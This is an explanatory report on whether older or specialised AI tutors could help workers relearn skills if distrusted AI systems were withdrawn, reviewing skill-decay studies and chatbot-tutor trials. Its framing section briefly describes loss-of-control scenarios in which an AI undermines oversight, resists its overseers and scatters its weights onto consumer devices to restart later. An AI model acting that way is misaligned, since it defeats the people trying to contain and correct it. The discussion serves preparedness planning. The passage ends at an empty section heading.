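# Using older or trusted AI systems as tutors to help people relearn skills

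## The proposal and the situations it is meant for

People who leave a task to an AI system for years tend to lose some of their ability to do it themselves. If the system then has to be withdrawn because its makers or a government no longer trust it, people must relearn the task before they can take it back. The proposal is to let other AI systems help them relearn it. The tutor could be an older general model, meaning one whose training ended before the distrusted system existed, or a specialised tutor, meaning software that teaches one skill or trade and cannot do general work. The simplest alternative to both is an offline store of manuals, archives and recorded demonstrations.

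A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, illustrates what taking a task back would involve. ENEOS Materials distills butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from a mixture of hydrocarbons there. Until 2022, operators at one tower adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. A reinforcement-learning program, trained by trial and error on a simulator of the plant, has made those adjustments for more than four years. It uses about 40% less steam than the operators did, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which co-developed the program. The two companies announced the program's formal adoption in a statement from Yokogawa (2023), after a trial of almost a year.

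Operators can still switch the program off and return to conventional control. If they had to do so permanently three weeks from now, someone who once made the adjustment dozens of times a shift would be starting again after a four-year gap, and someone who joined in 2024 may never have made it at all. A crisis over general-purpose AI might well leave a program this narrow running, but it would very likely disrupt the work that offices and hospitals now give to general models.

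One firm has been through something similar on a small scale. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) follows a Northern European accounting company that in 2015 dropped the software its accountants used for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. They had relied on it for seven years, or for more than ten according to *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). Management wanted one accounting system in place of several, and nobody distrusted the software. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. The old software had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and the accountants had not known that anyone needed to. Their skills were not clearly improving until mid-2017.

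The firm's employees relearned in a way that comes close to the proposal, using the obsolete software as a kind of teacher. They still had an offline interface to it, with past client records, and they exported its forms to Excel and tried to work out its logic from them. This settled some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they needed the software's manual, the tax rules, colleagues in other departments, workshops, compulsory courses and the vendor's consultants. The firm had lost only one program while everything around it still worked, and in a crisis fewer of these other sources of help might be available.

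### From loss of control to withdrawal

The crisis is a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger first. The case for preparing tutors depends on a withdrawal of AI systems, which a false alarm could also cause, rather than on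 the darker forecasts.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control more broadly. Their definition covers any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A hospital or plant therefore cannot know beforehand how much AI it would lose or how much warning it would get.

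Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the fullest picture of how far a response might go, and sorts the possible measures into three classes of rising severity:

- **Class 0** stays within a single facility. Its measures include closer monitoring, isolating the system concerned, or setting another AI against it.
- **Class 1** reaches into shared infrastructure. Authorities would shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cut or divide networks, and disable autonomous robots.
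- **Class 2** is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electric power. Gruetzemacher expects that it would harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and would keep it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether.

How long the measures last depends on what went wrong. Some failures are accidents, as when many AI agents drive one another into a spiral faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another usually ends the spiral, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly. An AI that actively resists its overseers calls for escalating measures, each kept in force until verification shows that the threat has gone. That could take a long time, because a hostile system might have scattered its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across consumer devices, ready to restart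 once conditions relax. The only sure remedy is to keep some of the containment in place indefinitely, though Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to choose this short of a near-existential disaster. Nobody could therefore promise the people doing the work an end date, and they might be filling in for a month or taking the job back permanently.

For someone who needs a teacher, Gruetzemacher's classes reduce to three cases. A partial withdrawal removes only the newest models, a general withdrawal removes all networked AI, and an infrastructure withdrawal also removes computing or power. These cases match the classes only roughly, since closing a few cloud regions under Class 1 could leave hosted AI running elsewhere. The narrowest kind of partial withdrawal, the suspension of a single model, occurred in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

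| Teacher | Partial withdrawal | General withdrawal | Infrastructure withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older general model | Available online or on local machines | Only as a copy on a disconnected machine | Only where a machine still works and has its own power |
| Specialised tutor | Available | Only if it needs no server or online licence check | Only where a machine still works and has its own power |
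| Offline documents | Available | Whatever people saved beforehand | Paper, plus files on devices that still have power |

The middle column is why open-weight models matter. Anyone can download their files and run them on their own hardware, so a hospital could keep one in storage. But during a general withdrawal, investigators may suspect that hostile copies are hiding on ordinary computers, and they would then want to inspect or switch off private machines running language models. Binders would not raise this worry, and a training simulator would probably raise less of it.

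### Who would be learning

How much help a person needs depends on what they could once do. A lapsed expert did the work well before the AI took it over. A half-trained worker learned part of it, often the routine part, and let the AI handle the rest. A newcomer never had the skill and must learn it for the first time, under bad conditions. Strictly speaking, relearning means regaining a skill one once had. The reduction in practice or time compared with first learning is called savings, which a newcomer doesn't have.

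The accounting firm had people at different points on this scale. An accountant whom *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* calls Sue had long experience with fixed assets before the software arrived, but had since lost her mastery of the manual procedures. Her colleague Amy joined at about the same time as the software. An earlier study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes Amy, under another label, as never having had the manual skills, whereas *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* describes her as having significant experience of standard cases but lacking depth in difficult ones. Since two studies of one office placed the same person differently, a manager sorting hundreds of staff in an emergency will also misplace some of them. A short test of what each person can still do would be safer than going by years of service.

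When a cyberattack took down the computers of the Ascension hospital chain, some veteran nurses remembered charting on paper, but many newer ones had never done it. One nurse recounts in National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* that she and her colleagues had organised a crash course by the end of her first shift after the attack. Key systems stayed down for roughly a month. Experience protected nurses only partly. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse who had charted on paper for about half her career, told KFF Health News that she nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong medication because she could not scan it as usual. She still had the skill, more or less, but she said going back to paper was "by no means the same" because hospitals no longer had the systems they once used to handle paper orders.

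People who once had a skill can also teach it. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back and keep production going (Briggs, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, 2019). Some Romanian doctors told Business Today that they coped with an attack on their hospitals partly because the switch to digital records was recent and staff still remembered the manual methods (*No screens, no systems*, 2026). An AI tutor is most useful where few such people are left, and their number shrinks the longer the AI has done the work.

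### What the proposal needs

*AI Debris* (2026) argues that an organisation's old capability does not return by itself when an AI system is removed, though organisations often assume it will. Skilled staff, unwritten know-how and people's confidence in their own judgement may all have gone in the meantime. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) sets a strict standard for firms that name human staff as their fallback: there must be enough of them, they must still be able to work without the AI, and they must practise often enough to stay able. A tutor is a way to repair a fallback that has failed this standard, and the repair has four conditions.

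For the proposal to work, the AI tutor must still run and teach correctly, and learners must become able to do the work without it in time. For example, even a reliable tutor fails if plant operators become competent a year after their plant has closed.

A system deserves trust for a particular teaching job when there is enough evidence that it teaches correctly, which involves more than factual accuracy, and does not work against the learner. Somebody also has to supply a full list of what the job being taught contains, because learners cannot ask about steps they do not know exist. The accountants did not know that depreciation differences had to be allocated, so a tutor that only answered questions would not have taught them how to do it.

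The third condition requires an unaided test, which learners take after the AI has been removed. Suppose a trainee completes nine depreciation schedules out of ten with a chatbot open and five out of ten with it closed. Only the second score indicates how the trainee would do if the chatbot were withdrawn, because the first measures the trainee and the chatbot together. Researchers have used the same kind of measure to detect fading skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

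Tests use different units, such as exam marks, minutes or errors, so researchers usually compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a group's scores spread around their average. Suppose trainees average 60 points on a test of valve settings, with an SD of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the trainees score between 50 and 70. A tutor that raises the average to 64 has an effect of 0.4 SD, which would lift an average trainee above about 65% of those who had no tutor. But in a group whose scores spread only half as widely, the same four points would count as 0.8 SD, so a large effect among very similar learners may be a modest gain in what they can do.

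How soon people need to relearn a skill depends on the work. Unpractised operators would use more steam running the tower at Yokkaichi, which a plant could tolerate for months, but medication errors on a hospital ward could not be allowed to continue that long. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that earlier work does not settle how long people take to rebuild a lost ability to check an automated system's output, so planners have little research to rely on.

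The speed of relearning could matter even before a crisis. Stopping an AI system does more harm when people depend heavily on it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists retained human expertise, independent fallback systems and tested transition procedures among the things that reduce that harm. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments are more likely to order a shutdown when they expect its harm to be manageable. If a tutor could cut a year of disruption to three months, an official might act on a warning they would otherwise ignore because a shutdown seemed too harmful. But the official would have reason to believe that estimate only if the tutor had already taught the job to someone.

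## Studies of forgetting and relearning

Psychologists have timed relearning since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, let them fade, and then memorised them again. Ebbinghaus expressed savings as a share of the first learning time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later. The savings are 5 repetitions out of 25, or 20%. By the same calculation, a nurse who first needed 40 hours of practice to chart on paper without mistakes, and needs 10 hours to relearn it after some years away, has savings of 75%.

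Savings in relearning drop quickly at first and then slowly. Ebbinghaus's fell from 58% after 20 minutes to 34% after a day, but only to 21% after a month. When Dros repeated the experiment with himself as the only subject, the figures were 47%, 32% and 4%. Two people in an earlier German replication still saved 26% and 20% after a month, and Murre and Dros can only guess at why Dros did so much worse. These curves don't show how much nurses or plant operators would save, since nonsense syllables lack the meaning that helps people remember a job.

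What they do supply is a way of thinking about who has something left to build on. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, start from the assumption that every minute of practice strengthens a memory by the same amount. Suppose someone learns a list in 60 minutes, and a third of the memory's strength survives a month. That third is worth 20 minutes of practice, so the learner has to put in the other 40. Savings are then 20 minutes out of 60, exactly the third that survived. The same reasoning covers people who stopped partway through their training:

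relearning time = full learning time − (savings × time already spent practising)

Ebbinghaus found that the more he practised lists on one day, the less time he needed to relearn them the next. A set of lists he had never studied took him 1,270 seconds to learn. A set he had gone through 64 times the day before, about twice as often as he needed to learn it, took 454 seconds. Between these two points, the time fell almost in a straight line, with each minute of practice on the first day saving about 20 seconds on the second. By this pattern, a newcomer would need the full learning time, a half-trained worker would need somewhat less, and an expert who had practised far beyond the point of first success would need the least.

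The straight line depends on people improving at a steady rate as they practice, as they seem to have done with the syllables. In most trades, beginners improve quickly and the last refinements come slowly. If people also forget those refinements first, relearning could take longer than the formula predicts.

### How much fades, and how fast

Researchers came to use savings less, partly because people memorise lists faster as they get used to the procedure. Most later studies measure how much worse people perform after a break. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 such studies, which found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Cognitive tasks and those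 requiring accuracy faded faster than physical tasks and those requiring speed. This is a problem for the proposal, because the work people hand to general AI models is mostly cognitive.

Krakauer fitted a curve to these results and got half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. A half-life here is the time it takes for half of the eventual loss to occur, which need not be half of the skill. On this curve, more than 99% of the eventual loss in cognitive skills and about 91% of that in physical skills would occur within a year, so an operator who had been away from the valves for four years would be hardly worse off than one who had been away for one.

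Planning on that would be a mistake. Krakauer worked from the meta-analysis's published summary trend rather than the individual results, and a curve of this type always levels off, whatever happens to real people in their third or fourth year. The evidence is also thinnest for long gaps. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, earlier reviews rested on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

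A fall in performance also doesn't show how long retraining will take. Memory researchers distinguish between how firmly a person has stored a skill and how easily they can recall it at a given moment, and Krakauer's model allows for skills that are still stored but have become hard to recall. Someone with such a skill would do badly on the first morning back but might be nearly as good as before by the end of the week.

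### A year away from microsurgery

*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss and recovery of skill. Thirty medical students in Helsinki and Prague with no surgical experience had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification, spread over four weekly sessions. A year later 25 came back, none of whom had done more than an hour of such stitching in between. They repeated the test from the course, closing a slit in a silicone tube 6 mm wide with 12 stitches, then did it again after a break of about five minutes. One of the researchers scored videos of the tests without knowing which test each came from, counting errors such as dropped needles and rating the quality of the work from 4 to 12.

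The median student needed 28.5 minutes at the end of the course and 34.1 minutes a year later. The table compares this loss with the students' gain from the course, also in medians.

| Measure | Gain from the course | Loss over the year | Share of gain kept | Loss remaining after second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25.6 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 76% | None |
| Errors | 41 fewer | 13 more | 68% | 5 more |
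| Quality score | 5 points | 2 points | 60% | 1 point |

These percentages are rough because there were so few students. The true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 86% for speed and from 25% to 92% for errors. The five extra errors on the second attempt could be due to chance, but the one-point drop in quality probably was not.

The students first gained their speed through eight hours of teaching and regained it in one attempt of about 34 minutes. By Ebbinghaus's measure, that would be a savings of 93%. This estimate is generous, since the students may not have needed all eight hours the first time. They also had not fully relearned the task, because their work was still rougher than before. A hospital that judged returning staff by their speed would let them back too early.

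The first attempt probably overstates how much the students had lost, because they had no warm-up, whereas they had made six practice stitches before each of the earlier tests. However, they could rewatch the teaching videos beforehand, which may have had the opposite effect by letting them relearn some of the skill before the test began. For a manager who has to sort staff in an emergency, the practical lesson is to test people twice, because a lapsed worker can look much like a half-trained one on the first attempt.

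Schildt and colleagues also compared students by how they had first learned. Ten had worked with an experienced surgeon and fifteen had learned from video alone, and the two groups had finished the course at a similar level. Over the year, the video group slowed by a median of 9.1 minutes and the surgeon's group by 3.9. The video group also made 18 more errors than before, compared with 4 more in the surgeon's group. After the second attempt, the gap in speed had narrowed to just short of statistical significance, but the video group still made more errors and did poorer work.

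The researchers rightly call this result exploratory. All five students who failed to return had learned by video. The surgeon's group had also made more errors at the end of the course (50 against 28), which left it less room to get worse. When the researchers adjusted for each student's starting level and the city, the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant, though the video group was still 5.5 minutes slower. If the result holds up, it suggests that skills last longer when somebody watches and corrects the learner. However, this applies to first learning. No student had a teacher for the second attempt, so the study can't show whether a human or AI tutor would have restored the lost quality.

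The students were beginners, who learn a lot in a few hours and so have a lot to forget. Schildt and colleagues add that the task may have been easy to relearn, and that people might not relearn harder ones as easily.

### Other surgical skills

*Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 studies, a few of which address relearning, mostly in laparoscopy (surgery through small incisions with a camera). The closest to Ebbinghaus's method is a 2010 study by Kahol and colleagues, in which ten first-year residents practised moving virtual rings on a simulator. Their scores fell significantly from the fourth month. They needed significantly fewer practice sessions to regain their earlier level than they had needed to reach it.

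Skill at harder tasks seems to fade more and also to recover more with practice. In a 2005 study by Windsor and colleagues, ten junior surgeons practised two simulated tasks until they stopped improving. When they returned for a later session, their scores, which combined time and errors, were 23% worse on the simple task and 81% worse on the complex one. During that session they improved by 20% on the simple task and 54% on the complex one, and they reached their best score in fewer attempts than the first time.

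Savings can also disappear. Maagaard and colleagues (2011) trained novices on a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The novices kept their skill for six months, but after 18 months without practice they had returned to their pre-training level. A refresher may prevent this. Kraemer and colleagues (2024) taught navy medics to open an emergency airway through the neck and tested separate groups at different intervals. About 32% still met the standard after six months and 14% after a year. In the group tested after two years, which had received one refresher session, 60% did.

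A study of students placing a cannula, the thin tube through which patients receive fluids, found a narrower benefit from earlier training than a later paper suggests. The later paper, *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that medical students with earlier training placed the cannula in 108 seconds six months later, against 168 seconds for students without it. In the original study, *Assessing Long-Term Skill Retention in Pre-Clerkship Medical Students* (Gibson, Terrell and colleagues, 2025), that difference appears only among students who managed to place the cannula. The trained students succeeded no more often than the others, needed about as many attempts and scored no better on a checklist of the steps. One training session had left them with some speed but, as far as Gibson and colleagues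 could detect, little other advantage, although success and correct technique matter more to a patient than speed. The microsurgery study showed the same pattern.

### Losing a skill without giving it up

Everyone in these studies had stopped practising, but doctors who keep practising with an AI's help might also get worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of examinations on the days without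 AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a 6% drop, meaning 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the program and paid less attention without it. If so, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like, and a tutor that explained it would help them little. They might have recovered just by working without the program for a while, but the study did not track doctors who stopped using it permanently.

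It is also possible that the AI had little to do with it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period as in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have revealed this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, counts that omission among the study's weaknesses, and also doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the patients in the two periods.

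A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn, and found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the program and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, it had returned to its starting level.

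The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Both results are consistent with a modest loss, though the Norwegian one is also consistent with no loss at all. Doctors in both countries still did part of the task themselves, whereas the accountants had left all of theirs to software, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what people lose when they stop doing a job for years.

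### Lapsed experts and newcomers

The proposal matters most for people who were once good at their work, but researchers have hardly studied them. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) reviews the evidence on how long health workers can stay away from practice before they need a competence check. Only one of the 12 publications that met its criteria dealt specifically with skill after time away. It was a survey of British eye surgeons after the pandemic had paused routine operations, and 29% reported difficulties on their return, but nobody tested their skills. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* likewise lists sparse data on fully qualified doctors among the main shortcomings of the research in that field.

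The best figures Main and Anderson found come from an older American study of 62 doctors who were assessed before returning to practice. Of these, 24% were fit to go back with little or no retraining, 69% needed a structured course, and the remaining 6% or so needed to repeat residency, the supervised hospital training that follows medical school. Older doctors and those with longer absences did worse. Most of the doctors needed teaching, but very few had to start anywhere near the beginning, which is roughly what one would expect if they had large savings in relearning, though nobody timed their retraining.

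Experience alone seems to protect skills less than one might hope. Krakauer cites research showing that airline pilots' manual flying depends far more on how recently they have flown by hand than on their total experience. Main and Anderson, however, report a comparison in which experienced surgeons kept their laparoscopic skills while novices fell back to their starting level. The details match Maagaard's study, in which, according to de Andres Crespo and colleagues, the experts kept operating every day while the novices did not operate at all. The study therefore cannot show that experts retain skills better without practice.

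The same review includes a small study of half-trained workers. Nofi and colleagues (2023) studied eight surgical residents who had left the operating theatre for two to four years to do research. The residents performed about as well on basic laparoscopic tasks as others at the same stage who had never left, but they were significantly slower at stitching, which is harder. A tutor for such people could perhaps skip the basics and concentrate on the difficult parts, if someone first identified those parts.

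None of this applies to newcomers, for whom the relevant evidence is how fast people learn a skill for the first time. Planners who count newcomers as lapsed experts will expect them to be ready far too soon.

None of these studies gave an AI tutor to people who had lost a skill. In June 2026 Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both colonoscopy studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A trial of an AI tutor would need a comparison group of lapsed workers who relearn without it. Suppose a nurse who once took 40 hours to learn paper charting relearns it in 10 with an AI tutor. If equally rusty colleagues relearn it in 12 with only the old manual, the tutor has saved two hours rather than 30.

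## Trials of chatbot tutors, measured once the chatbot is gone

Since 2023, researchers have run many trials comparing people who study with a chatbot tutor (a general language model used for teaching) with people who study without one. The learners were learning something new, not relearning a lost skill, so a hospital can't use these trials to estimate how much retraining time it would save. The trials do show how much of the benefit remains when learners are tested without the chatbot, and in some of them the learners who had studied with it scored lower than those who hadn't.

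This can happen because people learn partly through effort that a chatbot can spare them. Suppose an accountant is relearning how to draw up a depreciation schedule. Without help, the accountant has to recall which rule applies, try it, notice that the totals don't match and work out why. Recalling the rule makes it easier to recall the next time, and tracing the mistake is practice in finding mistakes. If a chatbot fills in the schedule, the accountant finishes sooner, with a better schedule, but gets almost none of this practice.

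A chatbot can also explain the rule in other words or point to the line where the totals diverge. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, use a simple model of both effects in which a student has to write an essay. The student can spend effort on research or on writing, and both build knowledge. Explanations from an AI make research more productive, but having the AI write the essay removes a reason to make any effort, since the student's own work no longer improves the essay. Whether the student ends up knowing more depends on which effect is larger.

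### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, some with only their books and notes, others with a laptop running one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. At the end of the session, everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

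One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also given it a correct solution to each problem and notes on common student mistakes.

During practice, students with only their books scored an average of 28 points out of 100. Students using GPT Base scored 14 points (48%) higher, and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points (127%) higher. On the exam, the students who had practised with only their books averaged 32. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5 points lower (17%, or about 0.2 SD), and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the book group. GPT Tutor's hints had prevented the harm, but students learned no more with them than with a textbook.

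Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch. Its wrong answers were another possible cause, since the two chatbots differed in two ways. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers put that question to it repeatedly for each problem, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in logic rather than arithmetic. But when it was prone to logical errors on a practice problem, its users' loss on the matching exam problem was little or no larger than on other exam problems.

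Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they had not. A nurse who feels ready after a week with a chatbot may also be mistaken, which is another reason to test returning staff without the chatbot.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

A chatbot with no restrictions can still help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay about it. Everyone could use an introductory text and the web. Some were also allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, and about 70% of them used AI. All the students took an unaided test straight afterwards and a second, unannounced one a week later.

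Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second. The session raised the scores of students without AI by about 1 SD, so on the first test AI added roughly a quarter to that gain.

Both figures are uncertain. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the result then was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The unaided essays students wrote in the second session also improved, by 0.24 SD, but that gain is about as uncertain.

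Whether the gain lasted seems to have depended on how students used the AI. About 61% of users worked with it, mostly asking it to explain things. They were 0.34 SD ahead of the comparison group on the first test and still 0.24 SD ahead a week later. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 SD better than the comparison group's. A week later, when they wrote on their own, these students did slightly worse than the comparison group, and they had also lost their lead on the test.

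That last group must have had fewer than ten people in it, and the students chose for themselves how to use the AI. Perhaps the less interested ones let it write and would have forgotten the topic anyway. To avoid the problem of students choosing for themselves, Contractor and Reyes looked for experiments that had randomly steered some users of the same tool towards learning from it, and found six. In four, steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. One of these was the Turkish trial, where the gap between the two chatbots was 0.18 SD. In the fifth, written advice got students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results. The sixth found no detectable difference in knowledge between students who used a tutor designed to guide them and students who used plain ChatGPT. So holding back answers often helps, but not reliably.

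### Programmers and office workers

Workers who must take back a job from AI would be adults with work to finish, and the trial closest to their situation is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The study, carried out at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

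The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). That gap of about 0.74 standard deviations is the largest harm in any of the trials described here. The programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more. Finding faults may be the most important skill for someone taking work back from an AI, and it is the skill the accountants needed when their balance sheets stopped matching.

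Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked. The sorting is exploratory and the groups are tiny, but the differences are large:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
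| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The slowest group also learned the least, although they were busy the whole time and might have looked like the most diligent learners.

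Shen and Tamkin probably made matters worse by telling participants to finish as fast as they could and paying them a flat $150, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they are a fair stand-in for experienced workers facing an unfamiliar part of their trade.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that could also affect retraining programmes. After Shen and Tamkin made the instructions stricter, about 25% still used it. They got a clean comparison only after moving to another recruitment platform and recording screens.

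Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such harm among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, used several sources to work out what was wrong with the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. With an AI assistant, less educated participants did 1.24 SD better on the task and more educated participants 0.83 SD better. When they then answered questions without the assistant, the less educated still scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had never had it. The more educated scored 0.07 SD higher, which could be due to chance.

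These follow-up questions came immediately and concerned the same case, so participants could do well just by remembering the assistant's conclusions. Cruces and colleagues therefore say the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning. Even so, people who relied heavily on the assistant and hurried remembered little. Those who relied on it just as heavily but spent more time than most on the task scored about 0.67 SD higher on the follow-up, although their replies to the boss had been no better. Participants again chose how long to spend, so some of this difference may come from conscientious people choosing to spend longer.

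### A tutor that students mostly ignored

Relearning a job would take weeks or months, and a different difficulty appears over that time. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The students attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions used Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its chatbot Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software without a chatbot.

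The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) per school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. Students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year gained perhaps 0.14 SD. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the chatbot had found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The practice alone could therefore account for the whole gain.

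Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this result. Khan Academy's leaders have called the tutor "a non-event" for most students. In the chat logs, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, and fewer than 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students used it no more than before.

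Holding back answers may be part of the reason. Students who want to finish an exercise have little use for a tutor that replies with another question, and some students simply demanded the answer. If so, withholding answers, which prevented harm in Turkey, also makes people less willing to use a tutor when they have a choice.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured arrangement on more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district. All the students practised on the same software, but only some had AI help, so this trial isolates the chatbot's effect better than the Khanmigo trial does. Some students also worked under a mastery rule, which tied their progress to showing they had learned the material, for instance by getting three answers in a row right.

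Students with AI completed fewer questions, but after a mistake they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. On a test a week later, the mastery rule alone did not help. The most encouraging results came from students who had both the rule and the AI, but even these were only marginally significant, despite the trial's very large size, and mostly limited to material from the first exercise. The results do suggest that a tutor works better when the software brings it in at the moment of a mistake than when it is only available in a corner of the screen.

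### When a teacher runs the lesson

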